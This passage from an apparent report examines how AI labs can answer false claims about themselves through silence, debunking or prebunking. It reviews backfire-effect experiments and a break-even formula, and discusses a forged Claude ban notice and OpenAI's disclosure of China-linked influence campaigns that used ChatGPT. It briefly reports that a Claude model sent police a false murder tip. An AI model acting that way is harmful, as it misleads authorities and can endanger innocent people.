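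The scale also measures reach and leaves out some things that matter to a company. A claim that calls for violence goes in Category Six however few people it reaches, which is sensible, but the scale makes no similar exception for a claim that reaches a few important people. A false story about a model's safety record could circulate among hospital buyers or legislative staff without leaving one community. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism, that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and misses those that don't need a wide audience. It quotes Anthropic, which reported in April 2025 that it had stopped a commercial operation using Claude to run fake social media personas. The company said such operations need new measures centred on relationship building, to be used alongside the Breakout Scale.

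Publishing early can also serve purposes that the scale doesn't measure. For example, other investigators could learn from OpenAI's report on a campaign that had almost no audience.

### Where editors and companies differ

When a 1920s newspaper ignored a Klan parade, many of its readers never heard of the parade. An AI lab can't suppress a rumour this way because it controls only its own statements, not the platforms where people discuss the rumour or the papers that cover it. If the lab stays silent, other people will keep talking, and most of them know less about the facts. The lab's silence therefore removes accurate information from the discussion, which is almost the opposite of what an editor's silence was meant to do.

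Editors and labs also have different motives. Donovan and boyd's definition of strategic silence requires the editor to act for the public good, and an editor who ignored the Klan had little to gain from doing so. A lab that ignores a story about itself may be sparing the public a pointless rumour or protecting its share price, and outsiders can't easily tell which. According to Nieman Reports, "strategic silence" was long a term in crisis public relations, and journalists in the mid-1990s used it for the Clinton administration's stonewalling over Whitewater and other scandals.

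Critics distrusted strategic silence even when editors practiced it. Erik Wemple, the Washington Post's media critic, thought it could conflict with the public's right to know. The filmmaker Errol Morris asked who gets the authority to decide. These objections are much stronger when the one deciding is the subject of the story, as an AI lab would be.

People may also read silence as an admission. The American Press Institute notes that declining to cover something can now be "as much of a statement as covering it", and this is surely more true of a company that doesn't answer an accusation. The suspicion is sometimes correct, because companies also stay quiet about real faults, at least for a while. In one case, police learned roughly two months late that a Claude model had sent them a false murder tip.

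How much readers can infer from a lab's silence depends on how the lab usually responds to claims. If it promptly denies every false story, its failure to deny one suggests that the story is true. If it answers only claims that have reached the press, whether true or false, and says so publicly, readers can infer very little from its silence about a small rumour. A lab with nothing to hide should want this. The drawback is that the lab must also answer when a story in the press is true and embarrassing. If it follows the policy only when it is innocent, it will soon lose the benefit.

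Silence makes most sense against accusations that no evidence could settle. In 2018, boyd argued that charges of anti-conservative bias against news and technology companies were a stunt, and that the companies had no way to "prove" their innocence. Their strained attempts to do so gave their accusers what they wanted. David Sacks's attack on Anthropic's motives was an accusation of the same kind. Anthropic would have done well to ignore it if it had come from an obscure account, but Sacks was advising the White House, so Anthropic couldn't hope to keep it from getting attention by staying silent.

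Companies can easily adopt some newsroom habits. First Draft's staff kept monitoring claims they had decided not to write about. When they did write, they sometimes left out links to the false material, and they put coloured labels on their screenshots to make them harder to pass around as genuine. A company can also answer a worried customer privately while saying nothing in public.

### Debunking as a middle course

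Craig Silverman, a verification expert, rejected the choice between silence and repetition before Donovan and boyd wrote about it. Presenting a study for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, he asked newsrooms to take a "middle ground" of responsible debunking, between "mindlessly propagating" rumours and "silent restraint". According to *How to deal with online rumours and debunking*, he thought five or ten minutes of checking is often enough to show that an emerging story has no substance. Until they know whether a story is true, reporters should tell readers plainly what is unverified.

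Silverman accepted much of the worry behind strategic silence and warned that even a mild association with a journalist lends a rumour credibility. His advice on how to word a correction is largely similar to that of Lewandowsky and colleagues.

In 2019 the Washington Post covered a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had slowed down so that she seemed drunk. The American Press Institute reports that the video had more than a million views before the Post's story, so there was little left to gain from silence. The headline began with "faked" and the story with "distorted", and the article focused on the manipulation rather than on Pelosi. The Post also treated Facebook's refusal to remove the video as news in its own right.

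A lab using this approach would have the advantage of being able to check a claim about its own product faster than any newsroom could. But it would also be defending itself, which the Post was not, and that makes the approach less suitable for labs.

Silverman's advice suggests a way around this. In political cases, he recommended quoting recognisable figures from the side that had spread the falsehood. During the rumour about ChatGPT and legal advice, OpenAI could have shared the retraction by Pedro Dias, who had helped spread the story, and added one sentence confirming that the model had not changed. That would probably have persuaded more sceptics than a company statement alone.

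## The case for prebunking

Rebuttal and silence are both ways of dealing with a claim already made, while prebunking starts earlier. Much of the case for it rests on the limits of correcting people afterwards. One limit is the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that corrections also often miss the people who need them, partly because those most inclined to believe the claim avoid them. Repetition raises belief most during the first few exposures, so a lab that takes two days to answer a viral post may be too late for many of the people who saw it.

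### From toothbrushing to YouTube

The American social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs that people accept without question. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (Compton, Jackson and Dimmock, 2016) gives the benefits of penicillin and of brushing one's teeth as examples. Someone who has never heard an argument against toothbrushing has never had to defend it, so even a poor argument might shake their belief. McGuire suggested that hearing a weak argument and its refutation first would prepare them for a stronger one.

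For about three decades, researchers mostly used inoculation theory to study persuasion. In the 1990s they began applying it to health campaigns, starting with teenagers and smoking. Later, a group around the Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek revived it as a defence against online misinformation, and the name "prebunking" caught on. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a climate study in which researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people about the subject, then gave them facts to answer with before showing them the misinformation.

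### The two parts of an inoculation

An inoculation starts with a forewarning, which tells people that someone may try to mislead them. Compton and colleagues call the intended effect "threat", meaning that people recognise their present view is vulnerable. This gives them a reason to pay attention to the rest of the inoculation. Companies may find the forewarning awkward because it has to make people slightly uneasy, and companies usually try to reassure people in their public statements.

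The other part is a weakened version of the false argument together with its refutation. Van der Linden and colleagues give the template "warning: people may try to manipulate you by saying X", followed by "this is not true, because Y". The refutation weakens the argument by showing readers its flaw when they first meet the claim.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) describes a good case to build a prebunk from. In 1995 opponents of climate science published the Leipzig Declaration, which purported to refute the scientific consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. People who know this are ready to ask who the signatories of the next expert petition are and whether they really signed it.

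According to Compton and colleagues, an inoculation only works as intended if the audience already holds the view it is meant to protect. This is a problem for labs, because plenty of people already suspect that AI companies spy on their customers and have no favourable belief to protect. Cook and colleagues are more optimistic, and cite research in which inoculation worked on people with different starting attitudes. Even so, a lab should probably expect its warnings to help undecided readers more than hostile ones.

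### Claims and techniques

A claim-specific prebunk addresses one false statement or story, such as a particular forged screenshot. To write one, a lab has to know roughly what the claim will be, have the facts to answer it, and keep the text up to date. If OpenAI had published a notice in 2025 saying that ChatGPT contained no ads, the notice would have become false when the company began testing them.

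A technique-based prebunk teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation wherever they meet it. The best-known examples are five videos, each about 90 seconds long, from *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022). They cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos use harmless, mostly funny examples, such as the Star Wars line "Only a Sith deals in absolutes" for false dichotomies. The researchers tested two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube.

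Roozenbeek and colleagues focused on manipulation techniques partly because facts are often hard to establish, while different falsehoods tend to use the same tricks. Roozenbeek called the videos "source agnostic" in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*, because they make no claims about what is true. That should appeal to a lab that people distrust, since nobody has to trust OpenAI to learn what a false dichotomy is. Technique-based prebunking also suits accurate but misleading stories, such as a headline about an alarming safety test that leaves out the test's artificial setting.

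The drawback is that a general lesson may not help people judge a particular claim. Of the five techniques, only emotional language clearly fits a forged ban notice, and a forged news page need not use any of them. A lab would need its own list of tricks, including edited screenshots, supposedly leaked documents and summaries that leave out a rule's key qualification. Even then, people can't tell whether a particular screenshot is fake just from knowing that screenshots are easy to fake.

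### What a lab can see coming

The strongest argument for prebunking by labs is that some false claims about them are predictable. Beth Goldberg, who headed research at Google's Jigsaw unit, said that manipulative "tactics and narratives are often repeated and can therefore be predicted". Jigsaw applied this idea in 2022, when it planned a campaign in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic against hostile stories about Ukrainian refugees before those stories took hold. An AI lab has an easier job because it knows its own product and often sets the date of the event that people will misread.

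Policy changes are the clearest example. OpenAI published its rule on legal and medical advice weeks before the rumour about it began, so the company had time to notice that readers would overlook the word "tailored". A sentence at the top saying that ChatGPT would still explain legal and medical matters would have answered the rumour in advance.

Anthropic had similar trouble in February 2026 when it changed its documentation on using Claude subscriptions with outside software. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), staff called the change a "docs clean up" that had caused confusion. Users had some reason to be nervous, because since January Anthropic had been locking out people who used such tools.

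In October 2026 Anthropic prohibited "sustained and needless" abuse of its models. TechSpot's headline, *Being mean to AI could get you banned*, left out both adjectives. The headline isn't false, since extreme enough meanness could lead to a ban, but a hurried reader might take the rule to be broader than it is and conclude that swearing at Claude once is enough. A lab could ask a few outsiders to write the most alarming headline they can from a draft policy, then answer that headline in the announcement.

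Test results follow a similar pattern, since a lab knows when it will publish a system card and can guess which finding people will repeat without its context.

### The forged ban notice

In January 2026 a user on X shared a screenshot of what looked like a message from Claude saying that the user had been banned and reported to the authorities. The post went viral. Anthropic told the technology news site BleepingComputer that the message was not real and that fakes of this kind recur. BleepingComputer put the denial in its headline.

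That last remark is the best evidence that Anthropic could have prebunked the notice. A company that has seen a forgery before can describe the next one fairly accurately and truthfully say that people are likely to see it. Saying so may make the warning more effective. In one experiment cited by Compton and colleagues, people who expected an attack on their views felt more threatened than people who thought one unlikely.

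The forgery was believable because Anthropic does ban many accounts. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 in the first half of 2025, or about 3,800 a day, so plenty of people have had a real notice or know someone who has. In the same period it received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. Anthropic's denial that it had banned legitimate accounts therefore makes sense as a reply to this post but would be wrong as a general statement.

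Anthropic also reports some things to the authorities. In those six months it passed 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. It responds to lawful data requests from police and governments. In August 2025, after finding that criminals had used Claude in a cyberattack, Anthropic banned their accounts and gave the authorities technical details of the attack.

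The obvious short refutation, that Anthropic never reports anyone, would be false, and so would the claim that every screenshot of a ban is fake. In April 2026 Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, posted a photo of a message suspending his account over "suspicious" activity. The message was genuine, and Anthropic restored the account within hours, according to AI News' *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how Anthropic also cut off an entire company, Belo, leaving 60 employees without Claude and with little explanation.

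A prebunk has to leave room for all this. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, by the University of Cambridge, BBC Media Action and Jigsaw, is one of several guides to writing one. By the University of Arizona's summary, it recommends a warning, a pre-emptive refutation and a "microdose", meaning a harmless example of the misinformation. Anthropic might have written something like this:

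A prebunk about fake Claude ban notices could open with a forewarning that people sometimes post fake screenshots of these notices and that readers may well come across one. It would then present a weakened form of the false claim, called the microdose, by explaining that a common fake says Anthropic has banned the user and reported them to the authorities, and that people tend to share it before checking because it is alarming. The refutation would say that Claude does not show that message. Anthropic does ban accounts that break its rules, and it does report some serious matters, such as child sexual abuse material, but it doesn't announce it with a notice like this one. The prebunk would end by explaining how to check. Users who think they have been banned can log in at claude.ai, where they will find an appeal form if they have been.

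The last part adds to the usual formula and may be the most useful. It gives worried users a step they can take even if they don't trust the rest, and it matches the procedure on Anthropic's help page about bans and appeals.

The weakest part is the statement that Claude does not show that message. Outsiders can't verify it, so it is closer to a denial than a refutation. Anthropic could strengthen it by publishing a picture of the real notice for comparison. This would give forgers a template, but Steinberger's photo and others like it have already done that.

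Anthropic would also have to decide where to put the text. On the help page, it would mostly reach people who have just seen a ban notice or are looking for information about one. If the company posted it to its followers on X, most readers would learn about a forgery they might never have seen.

### Objections in principle

Labs can't foresee most rumours, but prebunking may protect people even against claims it doesn't mention. OpenAI had no particular reason to expect a fake advertisement starring Alexander Skarsgård, or a parody post about connecting ChatGPT to people's DNA. Compton and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which refuting some arguments also protected people against arguments the message had never mentioned, an effect called "umbrella protection". Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that inoculation still requires advance knowledge of misinformation techniques.

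General warnings may also help a little. The Debunking Handbook, in advice reproduced on the climate-myth website Skeptical Science, says that even a broad reminder that the media sometimes publish claims without checking them can make people more receptive to later corrections. But a lab that warned customers every month about unspecified rumours would probably bore them. It seems more sensible to prebunk the few claims that recur and rebut or ignore the rest.

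A claim-specific prebunk may also teach people a falsehood they would never have encountered. Prebunking a claim that may never spread seems to conflict with the usual advice to repeat a myth only when correcting it. The risk is smaller for a forgery that keeps returning than for one a communications team has only imagined, because people are more likely to encounter the recurring one anyway. A technique-based prebunk mostly avoids the problem because its examples can be fictional. Anthropic could show a fake notice from an invented company, though readers might then fail to connect the lesson with Claude.

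The most serious objection is that a lab could use a warning to discredit fair criticism in advance. Inoculation makes people more resistant to persuasion, and nothing in the method limits this to false arguments. A tobacco company could have told smokers that campaigners would try to frighten them, refuted one exaggerated claim, and left them more likely to dismiss accurate warnings. Umbrella protection makes this worse, because refuting a weak criticism may also make people resist sound criticisms that the message never mentioned.

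AI labs would be tempted to do the same. Suppose Anthropic had warned its customers in early 2026 that people would soon spread scary stories about Claude, using the forged ban notice as its example. Some customers would have been more willing to dismiss the true report that Claude had sent the police a false murder tip. The draft above is meant to avoid this by describing one message and stating the facts that make it plausible. It also warns about a kind of forgery without suggesting that critics of Anthropic's bans are manipulating anyone. A lab could reduce the risk further by asking an independent fact-checker to write or approve the warning, since someone outside the company has less reason to group its critics with the forgers.

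## Whether a correction spreads the false claim

People who warn a lab against "amplifying" a rumour may mean that a correction will strengthen its readers' belief in the rumour, or that it will bring the rumour to people who would otherwise never have heard it. Either can happen without the other. A denial on every front page might introduce a rumour to millions of people and convince none of them, while a clumsy email to a few dozen customers could persuade most of them that the company is hiding something.

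The many psychology experiments on belief are of little use for estimating how many people a correction reaches, because the researcher decides who sees it. Outside experiments, that depends on the AI lab, the platforms and the press.

### Where the backfire idea came from

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous in 2010. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. The usual explanation is that people defend beliefs that matter to their politics. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, call this the worldview backfire effect and consider it rare. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, for example, tested corrections on more than 10,000 people, covering 52 issues chosen because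 backfire seemed likely, and found none that backfired.

A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, which might raise belief in it through the illusory truth effect, whatever the reader's politics. This possible result is called the familiarity backfire effect. People also forget the details of a correction sooner than they lose the vague sense of having heard the claim. A week after reading that vaccines do not cause autism, someone might remember only that they read something about vaccines and autism.

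The main evidence that a correction can spread the false claim came from a 2007 study by Ian Skurnik, Carolyn Yoon and Norbert Schwarz, who gave people a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour later, the readers misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts, and they thought worse of the vaccine than people who had never seen the flyer. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, describe the study as the only clear demonstration of the effect. Skurnik's team never published it, and no draft is available to download.

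The flyer still influenced years of advice. In the 2011 edition of *The Debunking Handbook*, Cook and Lewandowsky told communicators to avoid repeating a myth as far as possible. In 2020, Lewandowsky co-wrote the paper that called such advice unwarranted.

By then other teams had looked for the effect and failed to find it. One group compared several leaflets about the flu vaccine, including the original flyer, and found that all of them reduced misconceptions. The format that set myths beside facts did best, and the leaflet that avoided mentioning the myths did worst. Another group corrected false claims and tested belief up to three weeks later, including among elderly people, who should remember the details of a correction less well. Belief in the false claims always stayed below its starting level.

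The best remaining evidence that corrections backfire was a 2017 experiment by Sara Pluviano and others, in which 120 people read about childhood vaccines. A week later, those who had read myths paired with facts believed more strongly that vaccines cause autism and were less willing to vaccinate. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the experiment with 380 British adults in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023). They reused the original materials and added a group who saw ten myths labelled only as myths, the format that should be most likely to backfire.

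No format raised false beliefs, either immediately or a week later. This was also true among parents and among the third of participants most hostile to vaccines. Pairing myths with facts lowered false beliefs at first, but after a week the advantage over the control group was no longer statistically reliable. The bare labels had little effect, which fits the South Korean evidence that people respond better to a refutation than to a denial. The sample was too small to detect very slight effects, but it was three times as large as the original study's, and the researchers asked seven questions about each belief, while the 2017 team asked one.

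### Claims that nobody had heard before

The first encounter with a claim adds the most familiarity. Most people have already heard the false claim that vaccines cause autism, so one more mention adds little. Correcting an unknown claim may also suggest that somebody takes it seriously. A lab runs both risks when it denies a rumour that only a few hundred people have seen.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick ran three online experiments, with 1,718 American adults in total, to test whether corrections spread false claims. From 48 obscure claims, they kept 12 that hardly anyone in a separate group recognised. Six were true, such as "The national animal of Scotland is the unicorn", and six were false. Some participants saw the claims as social media posts, some saw only fact-checks, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each fact-check repeated the claim and added a green tick with the word "TRUE"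 or a red cross with the word "FALSE". It gave no explanation, because the researchers wanted to make backfire as likely as possible.

For the same reason, they usually waited a week before testing. They then asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, their agreement with statements that would make sense if a false claim were true. The table compares people who had seen only the corrections with people who had seen nothing. A higher score means reasoning more in line with the false claims.

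| Experiment | Participants | Saw nothing | Saw only the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 939 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, with an easy memory task | 408 for both versions | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard memory task | | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire effect, but only in these indirect questions. When the researchers asked people outright whether the claims were true, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The second experiment repeated the first with more people, and the effect disappeared. In the third, participants memorised a pattern of dots while reading, to imitate distraction. The correction reduced false belief when the pattern was easy but had no effect when it was hard. Across all three experiments, the data were about nine times more likely if corrections have no effect on people new to a claim than if they have one.

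In the second experiment, people who saw only the correction and took the test immediately scored 3.65, far below the 5.01 of people who had seen nothing. A week later that improvement was gone. Correcting a claim that people haven't heard seems to do little lasting harm or good.

The corrections in these experiments came from "Facts First", which the researchers introduced as an independent and objective fact-checking group. An AI lab denying a story about its own chatbot is neither independent nor objective. The claims were also trivia, so participants had little reason to suspect the fact-checker of favoring one answer. The result therefore applies well to a site like Lead Stories but less well to OpenAI's press office.

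Prike and colleagues came somewhat closer to a company's situation by putting their corrections inside invented news stories. In one, a football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the team chairman tells a press conference that this was not due to a failed drug test. Some readers had seen the drug rumour earlier in the story and others hadn't. The researchers were responding to an earlier study in which correcting a claim that nobody had brought up seemed to backfire.

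In their first experiment, 276 people answered open questions, such as what a good headline for the story would be. Readers who saw the drug rumour only in the chairman's denial were not significantly more likely to mention it than readers who never saw it. In the second, 604 people answered on rating scales, half of them a week later. Before running it, the researchers dropped the football story and one about a city's budget deficit because they thought readers would distrust those corrections most. Those were also the two stories in which false answers had risen slightly in the first experiment, though they didn't test whether the rise was statistically significant.

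The second experiment again produced no backfire. Immediately after people read the correction, it reduced reliance on the rumour by 0.89 standard deviations among those who had met the rumour first, and by 0.48 among those who hadn't. After a week the figures were 0.39 and 0.04. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, so the correction still helped the first group somewhat but had almost no effect on the second. A third experiment, in which readers had reason to doubt the corrector, gave mixed results.

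A believable correction rarely makes anyone believe a claim more, and most of its lasting benefit goes to people who had already heard the claim, so whether it is worth issuing depends heavily on who will read it.

### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic makes the dependence clearer. Let *h* be the share of a rebuttal's audience who had already heard the false claim. Let *d* be the fall in belief among them, and *u* the rise in belief among everyone else. The rebuttal lowers belief among *h* of its readers and may raise it among the remaining 1 − *h*, so it lowers belief overall when *h* × *d* is larger than (1 − *h*) × *u*. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

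*h* > *u* / (*u* + *d*)

Suppose a rebuttal persuades 10 in every 100 people who had heard the claim to stop believing it, and causes 1 in every 100 people who hadn't to start believing it. Then *d* is 0.10, *u* is 0.01, and the rebuttal helps if more than about 9% of its audience had already heard the claim. If a distrusted company writes the rebuttal badly, *d* might be only 0.02 and *u* as high as 0.05, and the rebuttal would help only if more than about 71% had heard it.

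If 100,000 people read the rebuttal and 20,000 of them had already heard the claim, the first company ends up with 1,200 fewer people who believe it and the second with 3,600 more. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *d* and *u* for a lab's denials.

Two experiments by Ecker and colleagues give a rough range for the break-even point. In the second, a week after reading, the correction had lowered scores by about half a point among people who had also seen the claim and had not raised them among people who hadn't. With *u* at zero, the break-even point is also zero, so any rebuttal that reaches even a few people who know the claim does some good. In the first experiment, which found a backfire effect, the correction raised scores by 0.34 among people who hadn't seen the claim and lowered them by 0.27 among those who had, which puts the break-even point at 56%. Both estimates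 are shaky, but they show how much the case for a rebuttal depends on *u* being small.

A lab can also influence *h* by choosing where to reply. When Karan Singhal answered Kalshi's post about legal and health advice, nearly everyone who read his reply in that thread had just read the false claim. If OpenAI had emailed the same words to every ChatGPT user, most recipients would have first heard of the supposed ban from the email. A reply under the original post, or a help page that people find by searching for the rumour, keeps *h* close to 100%, where even a poor correction is unlikely to do net harm.

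Waiting also raises *h*, which is in effect how First Draft's tipping-point rule works. But the formula leaves out the harm of people believing the story in the meantime. If a rumour is growing fast, a lab should probably count the people who will hear it tomorrow along with those who heard it today, which makes an early reply easier to justify.

The formula also covers only people who read the correction. Others will see just a headline or hear a half-remembered version from a friend. Participants in the experiments had to view each correction for at least three seconds, which is probably more attention than most denials get on a phone. A denial can also do damage without changing anyone's belief in the claim. Ecker and colleagues give the example of an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" and so gets people thinking about climate policy as a tax. Similarly, people may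 believe a lab that says its chatbot doesn't spy on users and still come away thinking about spying.

### OpenAI's report on a campaign that almost nobody saw

OpenAI supplied a good test of the audience question in June 2026, when it publicly answered a false claim that had reached almost nobody. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its investigators described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that they had banned and that probably originated in China. (PRC stands for People's Republic of China.)

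The investigators called one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for short English comments and cartoons about data centres, claiming that AI was driving up families' electricity bills. Fake accounts on X, posing as Americans, then posted the material beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients.

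The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments attacking American trade policy. The false claim about OpenAI came from a set of fake accounts on X, which began complaining in late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that this had harmed their lives. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have written these posts. OpenAI linked the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" because they repeatedly reposted that group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other.

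OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false" and gave evidence about the accusers, whose accounts were new, had few or no followers and were apparently already gone from X. It gave no evidence about the data. OpenAI therefore refuted the idea that the accusers were real customers but only denied the breach, so a suspicious reader could accept that the accounts were fake and still wonder whether the breach had happened.

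OpenAI put the claim in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found no sign that it had left X or that any real account with a large following had repeated it. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response. Nimmo himself wrote the report, according to the security news site CyberScoop, although under his scale the suggested response at this stage is to watch a claim without answering it in public.

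In the formula, *h* was close to zero. Almost everyone who learned of the alleged breach from OpenAI, or from a journalist quoting OpenAI, was hearing of it for the first time, and hardly anyone already believed it. The experiments suggest that few of these new readers would have believed it, so the report probably did little harm by spreading the claim. But it can't have done much good by correcting it either, and OpenAI needed some other reason to publish.

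### Why OpenAI published anyway

OpenAI wrote that the operation mattered, even though it did not seem to have changed public opinion, because it showed which arguments Chinese operators were trying out. OpenAI also wanted to help other companies, governments and the public recognise similar attempts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* adds that, according to an OpenAI official, this was apparently the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models to interfere in the data centre debate.

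The report itself contains some evidence that publishing details of failed campaigns helps investigators identify later ones. In 2022 a pro-Chinese network used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a mining company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, and then two of its competitors. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant described those attacks publicly, which allowed OpenAI to recognise a similar pattern in the attacks on itself. OpenAI also matched images from one account to an operation it had exposed in October 2025.

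Another reason to disclose the campaigns, which OpenAI didn't stress, is that its own product had written the propaganda. A company that discovers such misuse and tells nobody is hiding it, and people who worry about AI and persuasion have a fair claim to know how often it happens and how well it works. A finding that the campaigns failed is also useful to them, because it is evidence against the more alarming predictions.

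Still, these reasons mostly concern specialists. OpenAI held a call with reporters, but it could have reached those specialists with a technical paper and a message to X's security staff.

### What the coverage added

A Malaysian newspaper ran Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) the next day, including the company's view that the efforts had "little or no effect". The Indian news site Madhyamam repeated the claim about ChatGPT data along with OpenAI's denial. Few people had responded to the original posts, so even a modest readership in India was probably larger than the fake accounts' original audience.

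Yet most journalists ignored the data claim. Axios left it out, and so did The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). Journalists were much more interested in data centres, which Americans were already arguing about. The supposed breach got little publicity, although OpenAI could not have counted on that.

The data-centre story went less well. Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already", and OpenAI wrote of a "legitimate debate" and sincerely held beliefs, but some headlines left these caveats out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) at least left room for other causes. A few days later, *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers* (Hawkins, 2026) and then *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (Sharp, 2026) presented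 the accounts as turning Americans against data centres, which OpenAI had not claimed.

Neither the backfire experiments nor the formula can detect this kind of spread. OpenAI set out to expose one set of claims, but some readers came away with a new, mistaken claim that Chinese accounts had turned Americans against data centres. The new claim also happened to suit OpenAI, which wants many more data centres built.

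A Gallup survey found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, while a Harvard and MIT poll found 32% opposed and 40% in support. On either figure, tens of millions of people are opposed, and it is hard to believe that posts hardly anyone responded to changed their minds.

### Did the report taint real opponents?

People in the industry were blaming China before OpenAI said anything. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, claimed in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". The investor Kevin O'Leary, who was promoting an enormous data centre in Utah, accused a local nonprofit and a political consultancy of working for the Chinese government, and spoke of millions from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, found that the nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, took in about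 $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years.

Five days before OpenAI's report, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reported that trade groups were collecting foreign posts as evidence of a Chinese campaign. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA called the accusation "lazy and insulting" to communities with real concerns. He was responding to the trade groups, but his complaint explains why activists were so sensitive to OpenAI's report.

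Politicians and campaigners used the report after its release. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, issued a statement the same day and promised to keep investigating Chinese influence on the debate, though he granted that there were "legitimate questions" about data centres and mentioned that the posts had attracted no authentic engagement. FDD, a Washington think tank, drew on the report in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) to argue that some nations use deception to stop their rivals from building AI infrastructure. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to lead Republicans and supporters of AI to make further claims of foreign meddling.

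The critics focused mainly on OpenAI's interests. The Next Web called the timing convenient and argued that presenting the opposition as partly foreign served the company's agenda, however small the campaign was. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) made a similar point and added that the posts about electricity prices were largely accurate. This matters because the formula assumes that believing the claim is bad. If bills near data centres really are rising, a reader who comes to doubt it because Chinese accounts said so has moved further from the truth.

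Hindi (2026), writing for the University of Michigan, quoted Ben Green, who studies the politics of technology there. Green advised anyone who doubted that the opposition was real to attend a town hall meeting.

The criticism is mostly unfair as a reading of OpenAI's report. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI is not a neutral party, but also that the report doesn't blame foreign propaganda for public feeling about data centres. The criticism is fairer as a prediction of how people would use the report. Someone who wants to dismiss a protester in Utah as a Chinese agent can now cite one documented Chinese campaign, and won't necessarily mention that it failed.

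The same document also helped the other side. NPR used OpenAI's limited findings to show how thin the evidence was for a coordinated campaign, and quoted Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence operations at Clemson University, as saying "We haven't found much." If OpenAI had withheld its findings and a journalist had uncovered them later, the accusers could also have alleged a cover-up.

OpenAI could have reduced the risk without staying silent. Its title described Chinese operations "targeting AI debates" but left out that they had failed, and its text mentioned little or no observable engagement without giving a figure. A title that included the failure would have been harder to turn into a story about poisoned minds. At least one outlet did include it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* ends its headline with "achieved basically nothing".

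## Whether the public believes a lab that corrects claims about itself

In their third experiment, Prike and colleagues tested what happens when readers doubt the person correcting a claim, as many would doubt a lab denying a rumour about its own chatbot.

Each of the 276 participants read four short invented news stories. They had not seen the false claims beforehand, and each participant saw a claim mentioned in only two of the stories, as part of a denial. Readers tended to accept the denial in the stories about a house fire and a car crash. In the other two stories, the speaker had something to protect. A city spokesperson denied that building a stadium had caused a budget overrun, and an athlete's agent denied that the athlete was missing a match because of a failed drug test. In a pilot, 50 other people rated their scepticism about each correction from 0 to 10. The fire and crash corrections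 averaged 3.2, and the other two averaged 6.22.

On rating scales, the believable corrections reduced reliance on the claim by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with stories that never mentioned it. The doubted corrections made almost no difference. When participants answered in their own words, the doubted corrections made them rely on the claim more than if nobody had denied it. One participant noted that officials were denying any link between the deficit and the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena".

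This result is weaker evidence against labs correcting claims about themselves than it seems. People who have never heard of a drug test will hardly ever mention one, so scores in the open answers start near zero and can only go up. The rating scales, which don't have this problem, showed no backfire.

The researchers also didn't assign doubt at random. Every participant who read about the stadium read a story that the pilot group had found suspicious. The difference might therefore reflect distrust of the spokesperson, or just the fact that an expensive stadium is a good explanation for a budget deficit. To separate the two, a study would have to give some readers the denial from the spokesperson and others the same denial from, say, an outside auditor.

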